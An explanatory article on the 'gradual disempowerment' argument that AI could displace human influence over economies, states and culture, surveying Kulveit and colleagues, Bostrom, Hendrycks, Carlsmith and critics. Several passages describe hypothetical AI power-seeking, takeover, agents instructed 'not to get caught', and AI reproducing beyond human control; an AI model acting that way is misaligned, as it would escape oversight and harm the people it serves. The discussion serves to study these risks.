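# Superintelligence as a threat to human autonomy and values: could people be displaced by their own technology?

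## What the argument claims and where it began

Gradual disempowerment is a way people might lose influence over their own civilisation without anyone seizing it from them. Companies, governments and households would hand work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) piece by piece, each time because the machine does the job better, faster or for less money. After enough of these transfers, people would no longer direct their civilisation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where they count people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In October 2026 CBS News brought the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which quoted a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

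The argument concerns permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines as people having lost their influence and having no realistic means of ever regaining it. A loss that lasted a generation and was then reversed would not qualify. People could be numerous and rich and still be permanently disempowered.

Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of intellectual work. A person would no longer be the better choice for any intellectual task, and few people could check such a system's work unaided. But the argument can also begin with much weaker AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI improves steadily, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose degrees of control to AI "far below the level of superintelligence".

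### Jobs, extinction and seizure of power

Three better-known fears overlap with this one. The most familiar is that AI will take people's jobs. Mass unemployment might well be a step towards disempowerment, but it could also happen without it. Retired people do no paid work but still vote, own shares and sit on juries. A whole population without paid work would be disempowered only if its votes and shares stopped having much effect, and whether they would is disputed.

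Some people also fear that AI will kill everyone. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported in September 2026 that people in the AI industry think this could happen within the decade. Disempowerment is a different danger, since humanity could lose control of its future even if everyone lived to old age. But the two are linked. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales notes that people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the decisions that shape civilisation, and that a world run by systems without that concern would lack this safeguard.

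The fear closest to gradual disempowerment is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, usually in a sudden move. Bales sets out the standard argument that some AI systems will pursue goals and will tend to seek money, technology and political power, because these help with almost any goal. If such systems are capable and numerous enough, they may succeed. Bales doubts that AI will be insatiable in this way, but thinks the possibility deserves study. Gradual disempowerment requires none of these steps, and could happen even if every system involved did exactly what its owner asked. It also doesn't require power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain control over everyone else, though a population that had already lost its influence would presumably be easier to rule.

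### Aligned to whom?

AI researchers call a system aligned when it does what some person or institution wants, so the term is incomplete unless we specify whose wishes the system follows. A lender's AI can follow the lender's instructions perfectly and still leave borrowers worse off, and a ministry's AI can serve the minister against the voters' interests.

Kulveit and colleagues also call whole economies, cultures and states aligned to the degree that they give people, individually or together, what they want. They add that they are not judging whether such systems are ethical or just. A society in which each AI is aligned with its owner can still have an economy that drifts away from what most people want, so solving the technical problem of making an AI obey would not rule this out.

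They divide the outcome by severity. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Economic growth might even hide the change, with incomes rising while AI systems control more and more of the resources and decisions. In politics, elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. The cultural comparison is with many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and languages now have better tools and wider distribution than before, but who have little influence in the states where they live.

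Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy around them is rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains for human necessities might break down because too little money went into them. Cheap entertainment could remain plentiful.

Almost everyone would call the absolute form a catastrophe. The relative form is harder to judge, and Kulveit and colleagues waver slightly on it. They describe an economy no longer under human direction as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards hold up. Yet they say a culture largely produced by AI is "not obviously bad in and of itself", and locate the harm in people's weaker influence over how culture develops.

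### Three things called autonomy

"Autonomy" covers three different goods. The first is a person's self-government, or living by one's own judgement and values. The second is humanity's collective influence over its future. The third is freedom from domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices at will, even if it never does. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes delegating key decisions to AI, people feeling powerless, and the weakening of their minds.

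Bales more carefully distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, which roughly match these. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. Because it concerns the species as a whole, humanity would not be disenfranchised under a single human dictator, whose whims would still be human influence, so keeping humans in charge is not enough to protect democracy. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. The definition specifies illegitimate power because some power is harmless. For example, a basketball coach who decides how the team trains does not disempower the players, because they consent and benefit.

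People can lose one of these goods while keeping another. In an imaginary town, the council lets an AI write the budget. The drafts are excellent, the roads improve, taxes fall a little, and nearly everyone likes the system. The council still votes each spring, but it has not changed a line in ten years, and the last official who could have written a budget has retired. Residents still choose their work, friends and religion as before, so their personal self-government is intact. But they have much less collective influence, because nobody in the town now decides whether to fund the library or the bypass.

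The residents are dominated if someone can interfere with them at will. Suppose that courts bar the budget from affecting anyone's home, water or pension, and that no one, including the supplier, can change the system's priorities on a whim. The residents are then free in this sense, though they have no more say than before. If the supplier could rewrite the priorities overnight, they would be dominated even if it never did so and their daily lives were the same. Now suppose that in a neighbouring town the councillors write every line of the budget themselves and the public votes on it, but each voter asks a chatbot what to want and repeats the answer. The people of that town no longer govern themselves, even though the town still decides its own budget.

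An optimist could reply that the first town has only delegated a chore, as it delegates the design of bridges to engineers. Chin and colleagues offer a way to test this by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They observe that control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. The residents could lose control over which street gets new paving and still control what sort of place the town becomes. The worry becomes serious if they could not choose a different future and get it.

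Personal losses may also lead to collective ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots in practice, describes one possible way this could happen. Before workers have to compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with colleagues who use AI assistants. If those colleagues let the assistant's values replace their own, and win because they are faster, important work will come to reflect human values less, even while people still hold all the jobs.

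### From Butler to Joy

The idea predates the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler, then a young settler and later a novelist, treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving far faster than animals, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and thought they would probably be better off under its "beneficent rule". The letter is partly a joke (Butler writes that meat-eating has added to the happiness of sheep), but two of its points have lasted.

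Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. He also saw that this protection would weaken if machines learned to reproduce by themselves, and that people would have an interest in teaching them to do so. Kulveit and colleagues base their case on the similar dependence of institutions on human work. Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun and they are "acquiescent" in their bondage.

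Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, took up the theme in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that once machines could think, they would improve by conversing with one another, and "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reworked the letter. In that passage, Turing attributed the change to the machines' superior intelligence but did not say how control would pass to them.

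*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that people could lose control of a machine even if it were no more intelligent than they are. Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He accepted that people can criticise a machine's decisions in principle, but if it acts faster than they can follow, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". His example was a factory set to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He wrote that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose we really desire, which is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. Wiener also thought it self-contradictory to want a helper that is both intelligent and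 obedient, and imagined how often a clever Greek slave must have ended up directing a less intelligent Roman master.

The clearest early statement of the gradual argument is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and didn't learn who wrote it until he turned the page. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and criminally insane, but said he felt compelled to confront the reasoning.

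Kaczynski argued that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He rejected the usual stories, in which people knowingly hand over power or machines seize it. People would let machines decide more because the results were better. Meanwhile, society would grow so complex that no human could make the decisions needed to keep it running, and by then switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". The passage also raises the question of whose wishes the machines would serve. In its second scenario, humans keep control, but only a tiny elite holds it and everyone else is superfluous. Even a kind elite would reduce the rest to domestic animals, who might be happy but would certainly not be free.

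Joy also cited a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that in a completely free market robot industries would bid up the prices of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live, though taxes on the robots might support people in comfort for a long while. Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was speaking of humans merging with robots, and he seems to have been at peace with that. His answer offers little comfort about the drift Kaczynski described, which would also be gradual.

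Kaczynski's passage does not explain why people who saw the drift coming could not stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later looked for an explanation in evolutionary competition, and Kulveit and colleagues in the incentives of institutions.

### Decay that ends in collapse

Gradual disempowerment is easy to confuse with a related idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024). The paper divides existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an unrecoverable decline, by how the catastrophe happens. Under the decisive hypothesis, it is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one uncontrollable superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from many AI systems build up and weaken society until some trigger "causes unrecoverable collapse".

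Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have weakened societies for years, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already in trouble, and riots follow. Years of fake content have left too much distrust for a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that harm spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent.

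Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment both build up slowly, but in hers the systems that people rely on break, while in the account of Kulveit and colleagues they "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation". The two therefore have different warning signs and remedies. Sturdier power grids and markets would help against collapse, but they wouldn't help the town with the excellent budget, and an AI-run economy that never failed might be the hardest kind for people to take back.

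Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological objection to both accounts, arguing that each describes feedback that makes matters worse but omits feedback that would check it, so that society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". On this view, people will notice, organise and fight, and the future will branch in ways that neither account includes.

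### Where opinions divide

Some critics accept that gradual disempowerment could happen but think other dangers are more pressing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, guesses that it is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because humans can be selfish and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand them to aligned AI might be the worse mistake. Successionists go further and argue that it could be acceptable or even good for machines to replace humanity.

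These disagreements are partly about values, especially whether a life under benevolent machines would lack anything that matters. The rest are about facts. Could people without paid work keep their economic power through ownership or redistribution? Would governments keep serving citizens whose taxes, labour and military service they no longer needed? Are people already giving up their judgement to AI, and would an AI adviser loyal to each person protect them or make them more dependent? Could a society that saw the loss coming stop while its rivals carried on?

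## Bostrom: competition can eliminate what people value

Nick Bostrom argues that people might not stop such a drift because anyone who stopped would lose ground to those who carried on. He first sketched the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of the ways humanity could permanently ruin its prospects. The paper separates sudden extinctions, or "bangs", from "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation arises but then evolves, gradually and irreversibly, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only in traces. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone as a bang, but a whimper requires no such mistake. He outlined the argument that a whimper could happen in an eleven-step appendix, which he offered as a suggestive narrative and not a rigorous proof, and developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

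The later paper argues that evolution's path from microbes to minds gives us little reason to expect it to go on producing better things. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began before anyone there could wonder about it, everyone who did get to wonder would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long record of progress, as we do. Our record is therefore poor evidence that progress was likely. Even if it was likely, the conditions that rewarded minds like ours might not last.

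Bostrom describes two ways they could end. The first begins with uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run the mind as a computer program. Uploaded people copy themselves and compete for work. To save effort, they start buying mental functions from specialists, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. In the end the economy might consist of modules that nobody would recognise as a person, with no conscious being among them. For Bostrom, the catastrophe is that the wealth this economy produced would benefit no one, not that its minds would be made of silicon. He allows that a human-like bundle of abilities might prove most efficient, but sees no good reason to count on it.

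In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Friendship, humour, sport and music take time away from work, so workers who spend no time on them outcompete the rest.

Bostrom accepts that humans evolved to play and make art because these activities were useful, but they may not stay useful. He suggests that one of their uses was as a signal, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. More efficient signals may replace them. Lenders already prefer a bank statement to an expensive watch as evidence of wealth, and if auditors could inspect minds directly, people would no longer need wit or dancing to demonstrate the quality of theirs.

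### The logic and the arithmetic

The argument depends on four conditions. Agents must vary, so that some spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake while others put everything into growth. Bostrom calls the former "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, or hobbyists. Agents' successors must inherit these habits, as an exact copy of an upload would, or as a company keeps its policies when the staff change. The habits must affect growth, as they do when agents spend money on parties instead of reinvesting it. Finally, there must be no authority able to restrain the fastest growers. If these conditions hold, the growers' share of resources rises year after year, even if almost everyone would prefer otherwise.

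People today seem to be an exception, since most couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom thinks this is temporary. The Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, averaged nine children per woman, and over enough generations such habits would spread. Human generations are slow, but a population of uploads or AI systems could double in days. Such minds could also foresee which traits would lose and drop them in advance.

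To estimate how quickly this could happen, suppose that agents who spend on what they value hold 99% of all wealth and pure growers hold 1%. If the growers' wealth grows faster by *g* a year, compounded continuously, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's after *t* years is *e*^(*gt*)/99. The two groups have equal wealth when *e*^(*gt*) = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / *g*, or about 4.6 / *g*.

| Growers' advantage, in percentage points a year | Years until shares are equal | Years until growers hold 99% |
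|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 919 |
| 10 | 46 | 92 |
| 50 | 9 | 18 |

The starting share matters much less than the growth rate. If the growers began with 0.01% of resources instead of 1%, a 10-point advantage would let them catch up in 92 years instead of 46. So keeping such agents rare would only delay this. The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts, and a gap of 50 points is plausible only in an economy growing far faster than any so far.

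It also doesn't show whether the hobbyists become poor. If their wealth grows at 2% a year and the growers' at 3%, the shares are equal after 460 years, by which time the hobbyists are about 9,800 times richer than when they started. Bostrom, too, separates relative defeat from absolute defeat, by which he means extinction. In the 2004 paper, he calls even relative defeat a disaster, because the growers would use up space and matter that others could have put to better use. He was less certain in 2002, when he wrote that it might or might not count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. He also points out that property-owning robots with no feelings could leave everyone else better off if they added enough to total wealth.

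### A rich society with nobody in it

Bostrom's best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is mainly about a different danger, a sudden takeover by a single AI. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* gives as its central thesis that a rapid explosion of machine intelligence could plausibly end, by default, in the extinction of human civilisation. The book's second argument, the evolutionary one, appears in chapter 11, which covers "multipolar" outcomes, where many powers compete and none takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading guide to the book, notes that Bostrom gave these outcomes little space.

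In a passage reprinted in Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, Bostrom writes that once employers can copy a worker as cheaply as a file, people may remain competitive only where customers simply prefer human work, as some now prefer handmade goods. Income would then go to the owners of capital. If newly created minds could draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers would grow until each had barely enough to exist, the trap the economist Thomas Malthus described for human populations. Requiring parents to provide for their own offspring or copies would prevent this.

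Most biological humans might then be "idle rentiers", very poor people who live on savings or state payments and can't afford the anti-ageing medicine that exists. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading guide, calls this possible but not especially likely, because people who owned some capital would do well as long as nobody took it and their population didn't grow too fast.

Bostrom also asks what the machine workers' lives would be like, since they would vastly outnumber these people. In an excerpt published as Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), he reasons that the owners of an emulated mind could adjust its mood and would choose whichever mood made it most productive. That might be joyful eagerness, and the workers could live delightfully in virtual mountain palaces. It might equally be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom doesn't predict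 either, but argues that competition would determine the mood without regard to the worker.

As AI designs became less like human minds, the AIs might have no feelings at all. The result could be a society of economic and technological marvels with no one to benefit from them. The passage that opens Raemon's *Takeoff & Takeover* (2022) calls this "a Disneyland with no children". Such a society is possible only if consciousness can be removed from a highly intelligent system without making it less capable, and nobody knows whether it can. If every mind able to reason about itself is conscious, competition could not produce a society without conscious beings, though it could still make those beings miserable.

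The economist Robin Hanson thinks a world of many competing powers is more likely than a single takeover, and he has described one in far more detail than Bostrom. *The Age of Em* (2016) is his forecast of an economy run by emulated people, or "ems". Most are copies of a small number of unusually productive humans, and they work long hours for wages close to subsistence. Biological humans have stopped working and live on their investments. This is close to Bostrom's dystopia, but Hanson doesn't present it as one. In remarks quoted in the second reading guide, he compares people who recoil from such descendants to parents about to disown a child. He says that foragers despised the ways of farmers, and that farmers despised the ways of industrial workers. He asks readers to consider how the new era looks to those living in it before they reject it, though he says he couldn't confidently call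 readers wrong if they still rejected it.

Hanson's comparison weakens one part of Bostrom's case. Some of what we would miss may be the habits of one period, and the ems might have pleasures and loyalties of their own. But the comparison doesn't apply to the empty society, because no one there has a point of view we could take.

### Wild machines or bred ones

Bostrom and Hanson wrote mostly about uploads, which don't exist. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied the evolutionary argument to the AI that companies were already building. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will promote their own spread with little regard for people.

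In his illustration, companies give their AI agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. Most tell the agent not to break the law, but a less scrupulous company tells it not to get caught. That company's agent has slightly more options, so it sometimes makes money where the others could not, and rivals copy it. Meanwhile, managers stop checking the work of systems that have gone months without an error. Once AI systems help to design their successors, many generations could pass within minutes. A laboratory that built a perfectly considerate AI would not solve the problem, because others would build less considerate ones that outcompeted it.

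In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems don't evolve in the way this argument requires. They argue that selection becomes less like the blind process Darwin described as intelligent planners direct more of it. People decide which AI systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate, and they can select for docility and obedience. Even a fiercely competitive market might reward those traits, since few customers want a product that secretly works against them. But they accept that superintelligent systems which "went feral" and reproduced without human control would be dangerous.

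The researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have warned that AI capable of evolving could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry answered that the danger depends entirely on what selection rewards and who controls the AI's reproduction, and added that the three researchers seem to agree.

The breeding objection works well when the buyer of an AI system is also the person it might harm. It works less well for the agent told not to get caught, which does what its owner wants but harms other people. People's control over AI reproduction can also weaken gradually if they keep approving new systems while understanding them less and less.

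The objection has much less force against Bostrom, because his argument doesn't require selfish machines. Breeders compete too, so a company whose AI is perfectly obedient can still lose to a rival that spends less on everything except growth, even if the rival's AI is just as obedient.

### Can patient people keep up?

A better test of Bostrom's argument is whether the hobbyists would have to grow more slowly at all. Competition penalises spending rather than the values behind it, so someone who loves music could avoid the penalty by investing all their money now and paying for concerts later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the general version of this idea the "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that people with good aims can copy their rivals' methods of gathering resources and differ only in how they finally use them.

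If the holders of the 99% reinvest as much as the growers do, the shares never change. If they spend enough that their holdings grow a tenth of a percentage point a year more slowly, the growers still need about 4,600 years to draw level.

People also don't have to do the work themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has examined whether goodness can compete, separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their sleeping children don't do the guarding, but it still serves what they care about. Similarly, AI systems might earn money and defend property on people's behalf even if human labour became worthless. This is a serious reply to the claim that people must lose once machines do everything better.

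But this strategy works only if savers can eventually spend. If the competition never ends, the music lover never gets to the concert, and savers live just as pure growers do. Bostrom gives three further reasons why a free market might not protect what people value. Stronger agents might steal from weaker ones, or get governments to write laws in their favour. The savers' values might change over a very long wait, or their descendants might not share them. And if people want flourishing lives to exist in the far future, each can leave the funding to everyone else, so nobody pays.

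Carlsmith adds that some values are themselves a competitive disadvantage. People who refuse to lie, who have fragile human bodies to protect, or who stop to think before acting can't copy every strategy of a rival without these constraints. His extreme case is an agent he compares to a locust, which wants only to consume and expand. It might use up a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would hold back. The usual remedy for a wasteful race is an agreement, since all sides want to avoid the waste, but a locust would have no interest in one because it wants to race.

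It is unknown whether locusts would win. That depends on whether wasting resources really makes them faster, and on whether defenders could hold territory against an attacker with more resources. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that war in space would favour the defender, but he doesn't share their confidence. Bostrom doesn't say that the less efficient side must die out, either. Unlike plants and animals, intelligent agents can form alliances, and some hobbyists might negotiate to join the winning alliance in return for permanent protection.

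So patience reduces Bostrom's conclusion from a near-certainty to a possibility that depends on theft, changing values or unusually ruthless rivals. None of these is far-fetched over centuries.

### The singleton and its price

Bostrom considers two ways of preventing the outcome. One is to stop pure growers from arising, but this would require a static society without experiment. He also thinks it is too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. The other is to change incentives so that flourishing becomes a winning strategy. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that still enjoy things.

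A single country could do this within its borders, but the policy would slow its growth. Countries without the tax would pull ahead, and the selection that the government had stopped among its citizens would continue among states. Bostrom therefore concludes that reliable control of the process would require a singleton, his term for a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. With no outside rivals, it could be inefficient without being outcompeted. Bostrom argues that a singleton is the only remedy if evolution leads to a terrible outcome by default, but he doesn't claim to know that it does.

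The danger of a singleton is that an oppressive one might last forever, as Bostrom acknowledges at the end of the 2004 paper. His 2002 catalogue of existential risks had already included a misguided world government that halts progress and a repressive global regime, so his remedy for one existential risk would make two others on his list more likely. Carlsmith considers the same choice and compares the guardians of such an order to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on locust-like competitors. But he suspects that an unrestrained world might be less bleak than it sounds, because competitors that can build spaceships must at least be intelligent and may well be conscious.

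How alarming Bostrom's remedy is depends partly on how broadly one interprets "singleton". His examples include a world dictatorship and an all-powerful machine, but also a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a shared moral code that people everywhere enforce. A treaty on AI among a few major states would qualify if it covered everyone who mattered and nobody could leave or cheat. Such a treaty would be much less frightening than a world dictator, though no treaty in history has met those conditions.

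## Kulveit and colleagues: institutions serve people because they need them

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud start from existing institutions rather than, as Bostrom does, from agents that value different things and compete for resources. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have because they depend on human work and thought. An employer must pay staff enough to keep them, and even a tyrant has to feed the army. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Once AI can do the work and the fighting, that protection could disappear.

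The six published their argument in January 2025. In July they presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make the six claims below, in this order. Some describe the world as it is, and others predict how AI will change it.

| Claim | Observation or prediction |
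|---|---|
| 1. Economies, governments and similar systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will | Observation |
| 2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought | Observation for the explicit part; a theory about the past for the implicit part |
| 3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and results may drift away from what people want | Prediction |
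| 4. Where a system already rewards results that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Prediction, based on an observation about current rewards |
| 5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest | Observation, extended to conditions nobody has seen |
| 6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive | Prediction |

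Current systems have produced wars and pollution, but 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, defends the claim that they broadly serve people. It points out that humanity has become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly the whole argument but thinks the word "broadly" hides how often institutions serve people terribly. He thinks they get away with it because there is so much surplus to waste. If he is right, an AI economy with a far larger surplus might keep people comfortable while serving them even worse.

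Nobody can directly check the claim about implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues write that this influence is hard to notice "because we have never seen its absence". The nearest evidence is the record of bad governments. States have seized property, revoked rights and led people into genocide, but they all still needed people. That need left people some influence, which helped to bring these states down when they failed to meet basic needs. A state that had AI in the relevant jobs could survive even if it failed to meet those needs.

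A reader of Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), objected that modern economies support a great many people who contribute nothing to them. If institutions look after only those they need, why do they pay for the care of someone too disabled to work? Another reader answered that workers care about their relatives, so a system that needs the workers ends up looking after their families too. Another possible explanation is that voters believe disabled people deserve care and make governments provide it. Under the first explanation, this care will end when nobody needs workers, but under the second it could last as long as votes influence what governments do.

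### Explicit and implicit influence

People exert explicit influence when they deliberately try to steer an institution, for example by voting, striking or taking their business elsewhere. Implicit influence doesn't require that intention. Suppose a minister wants to stop paying pensions in a town that voted for the opposition. The order would have to pass through hundreds of officials, some of whom have parents in the town. A few would lose the file, demand the instruction in writing or call a journalist. The minister knows this and may never give the order. No constitution mentions this check, and the ministry would remove it without a vote if it automated its pensions office to save money.

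Many explicit powers also depend on implicit ones. Workers whose employer has already replaced them can still go on strike, but the strike won't cost the employer anything. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks something similar is true of politics. He doubts that the link between taxation and representation is as important as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and thinks they leave out people's ability to rebel. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and working, and to worry about an uprising if they went too far.

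### The economy

In the economy, competition pushes companies to replace people. A company that replaces its accountants with cheaper AI can cut its prices, and its rivals must do the same or lose customers. The change is fast because raising and training an accountant takes more than twenty years, while a company with enough computers can copy an AI accountant in minutes. People will also react before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to read scans better than any radiologist has little reason to spend ten years learning to read them, and a government may build data centres instead of medical schools. Some people who could have stayed competitive, or at least checked the AI's work, will therefore never get the training.

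Earlier machines replaced workers too, but each could do only a few things, so people found other work. AI that matched people at most intellectual tasks could take the new jobs as well.

At first, this would feel like success to the people in charge. In a sketch by 80,000 Hours, a financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its competitors, who then copy it. Later, a company's board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Boards would still have the legal power to overrule their AIs, but they would have good reason not to use it.

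People also steer the economy as customers, and most pay with their wages. If wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary households want and more reason to supply governments, other companies and the owners of capital. Households might still live well on cheap goods but have little effect on what the economy builds, which would be a relative loss of economic power. In an absolute loss, they couldn't pay for food and energy.

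*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will own the machines, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to human owners of capital. A few people might then hold most of the wealth, but humanity's share would not fall. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore needs a seventh claim, that owners will increasingly let AI systems run themselves because anyone who supervises them will lose to someone who doesn't.

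Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy. They owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He told Wiblin it isn't clear that people's property rights would survive in a vast machine economy where they neither produced anything nor made the decisions. How well ownership could replace wages is largely an empirical question.

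### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. People copy beliefs, songs and customs from one another with small changes, and some versions spread better than others. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, which has limited how much they could harm those people. For example, the Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade sex, had thousands of members in the 19th century and have almost none today.

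This limit weakens if AI systems can write and recommend material and respond to one another without people. An idea could then spread because AI systems pass it on, even if it harms people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects much of the wider argument but accepts that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that it will lose this constraint when nobody needs their labour.

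The same response argues that people would still be the audience. They have a strong instinct not to die and, if they stayed rich, could pay for culture that did them good. Those who chose addictive or destructive culture would visibly suffer, and others would copy those who flourished. This is a real check, but it requires people to recognise which influences are harming them. People's wants also come partly from their culture, so if AI produced most of what they read and watched, it would shape the demand meant to restrain it.

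After a relative loss of cultural influence, people would still make art and argue about politics, but they would have little effect on which ideas spread. In an absolute loss, the dominant ideas would be dangerous to people, who could no longer change them and might even come to believe that humans were a waste of resources.

### The state

States need money, force and administration, and they have historically relied on people for all three. Much of their revenue comes from taxes on people's work and spending. Governments have fallen when soldiers and police refused to fire on crowds. Officials and judges have to understand the law to apply it. With advanced AI, a government could live on taxes from AI companies, as some states now live on oil. It could use automated surveillance and weapons, and its laws could become so complex that nobody could follow them without AI.

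This could happen without any politician wanting it. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects voters to elect candidates who promise to protect jobs and keep humans in control, and that the winners will find they can't keep those promises. A country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals, so any party in power would face the same constraint.

Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest. Most people now have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, he argues, a state that allowed today's forms of protest would collapse. Governments also have to leave people free to move around and do business today because they need people to work, and that reason would disappear.

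Wiblin pointed out the tension in saying that people would lose their power because they had become such effective campaigners, and Duvenaud agreed that he meant this. But Duvenaud's prediction depends on whether governments acquire automated police before mass unemployment. If they do, they could suppress the protests. If mass unemployment comes first, they would face an unusually angry and well-organised electorate while still relying on human police, many of whom would have unemployed relatives.

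A country whose citizens suffered a relative loss of political influence would resemble the town with the excellent budget. In an absolute loss, citizens couldn't stop the state from taking their property or letting them go hungry.

### When one repair creates another problem

People can use each of these systems to correct the others. Voters can tax companies, and customers can boycott a company that corrupts politicians. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the systems can also influence each other in harmful ways. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. That gets them looser rules and larger profits, which pay for more lobbying.

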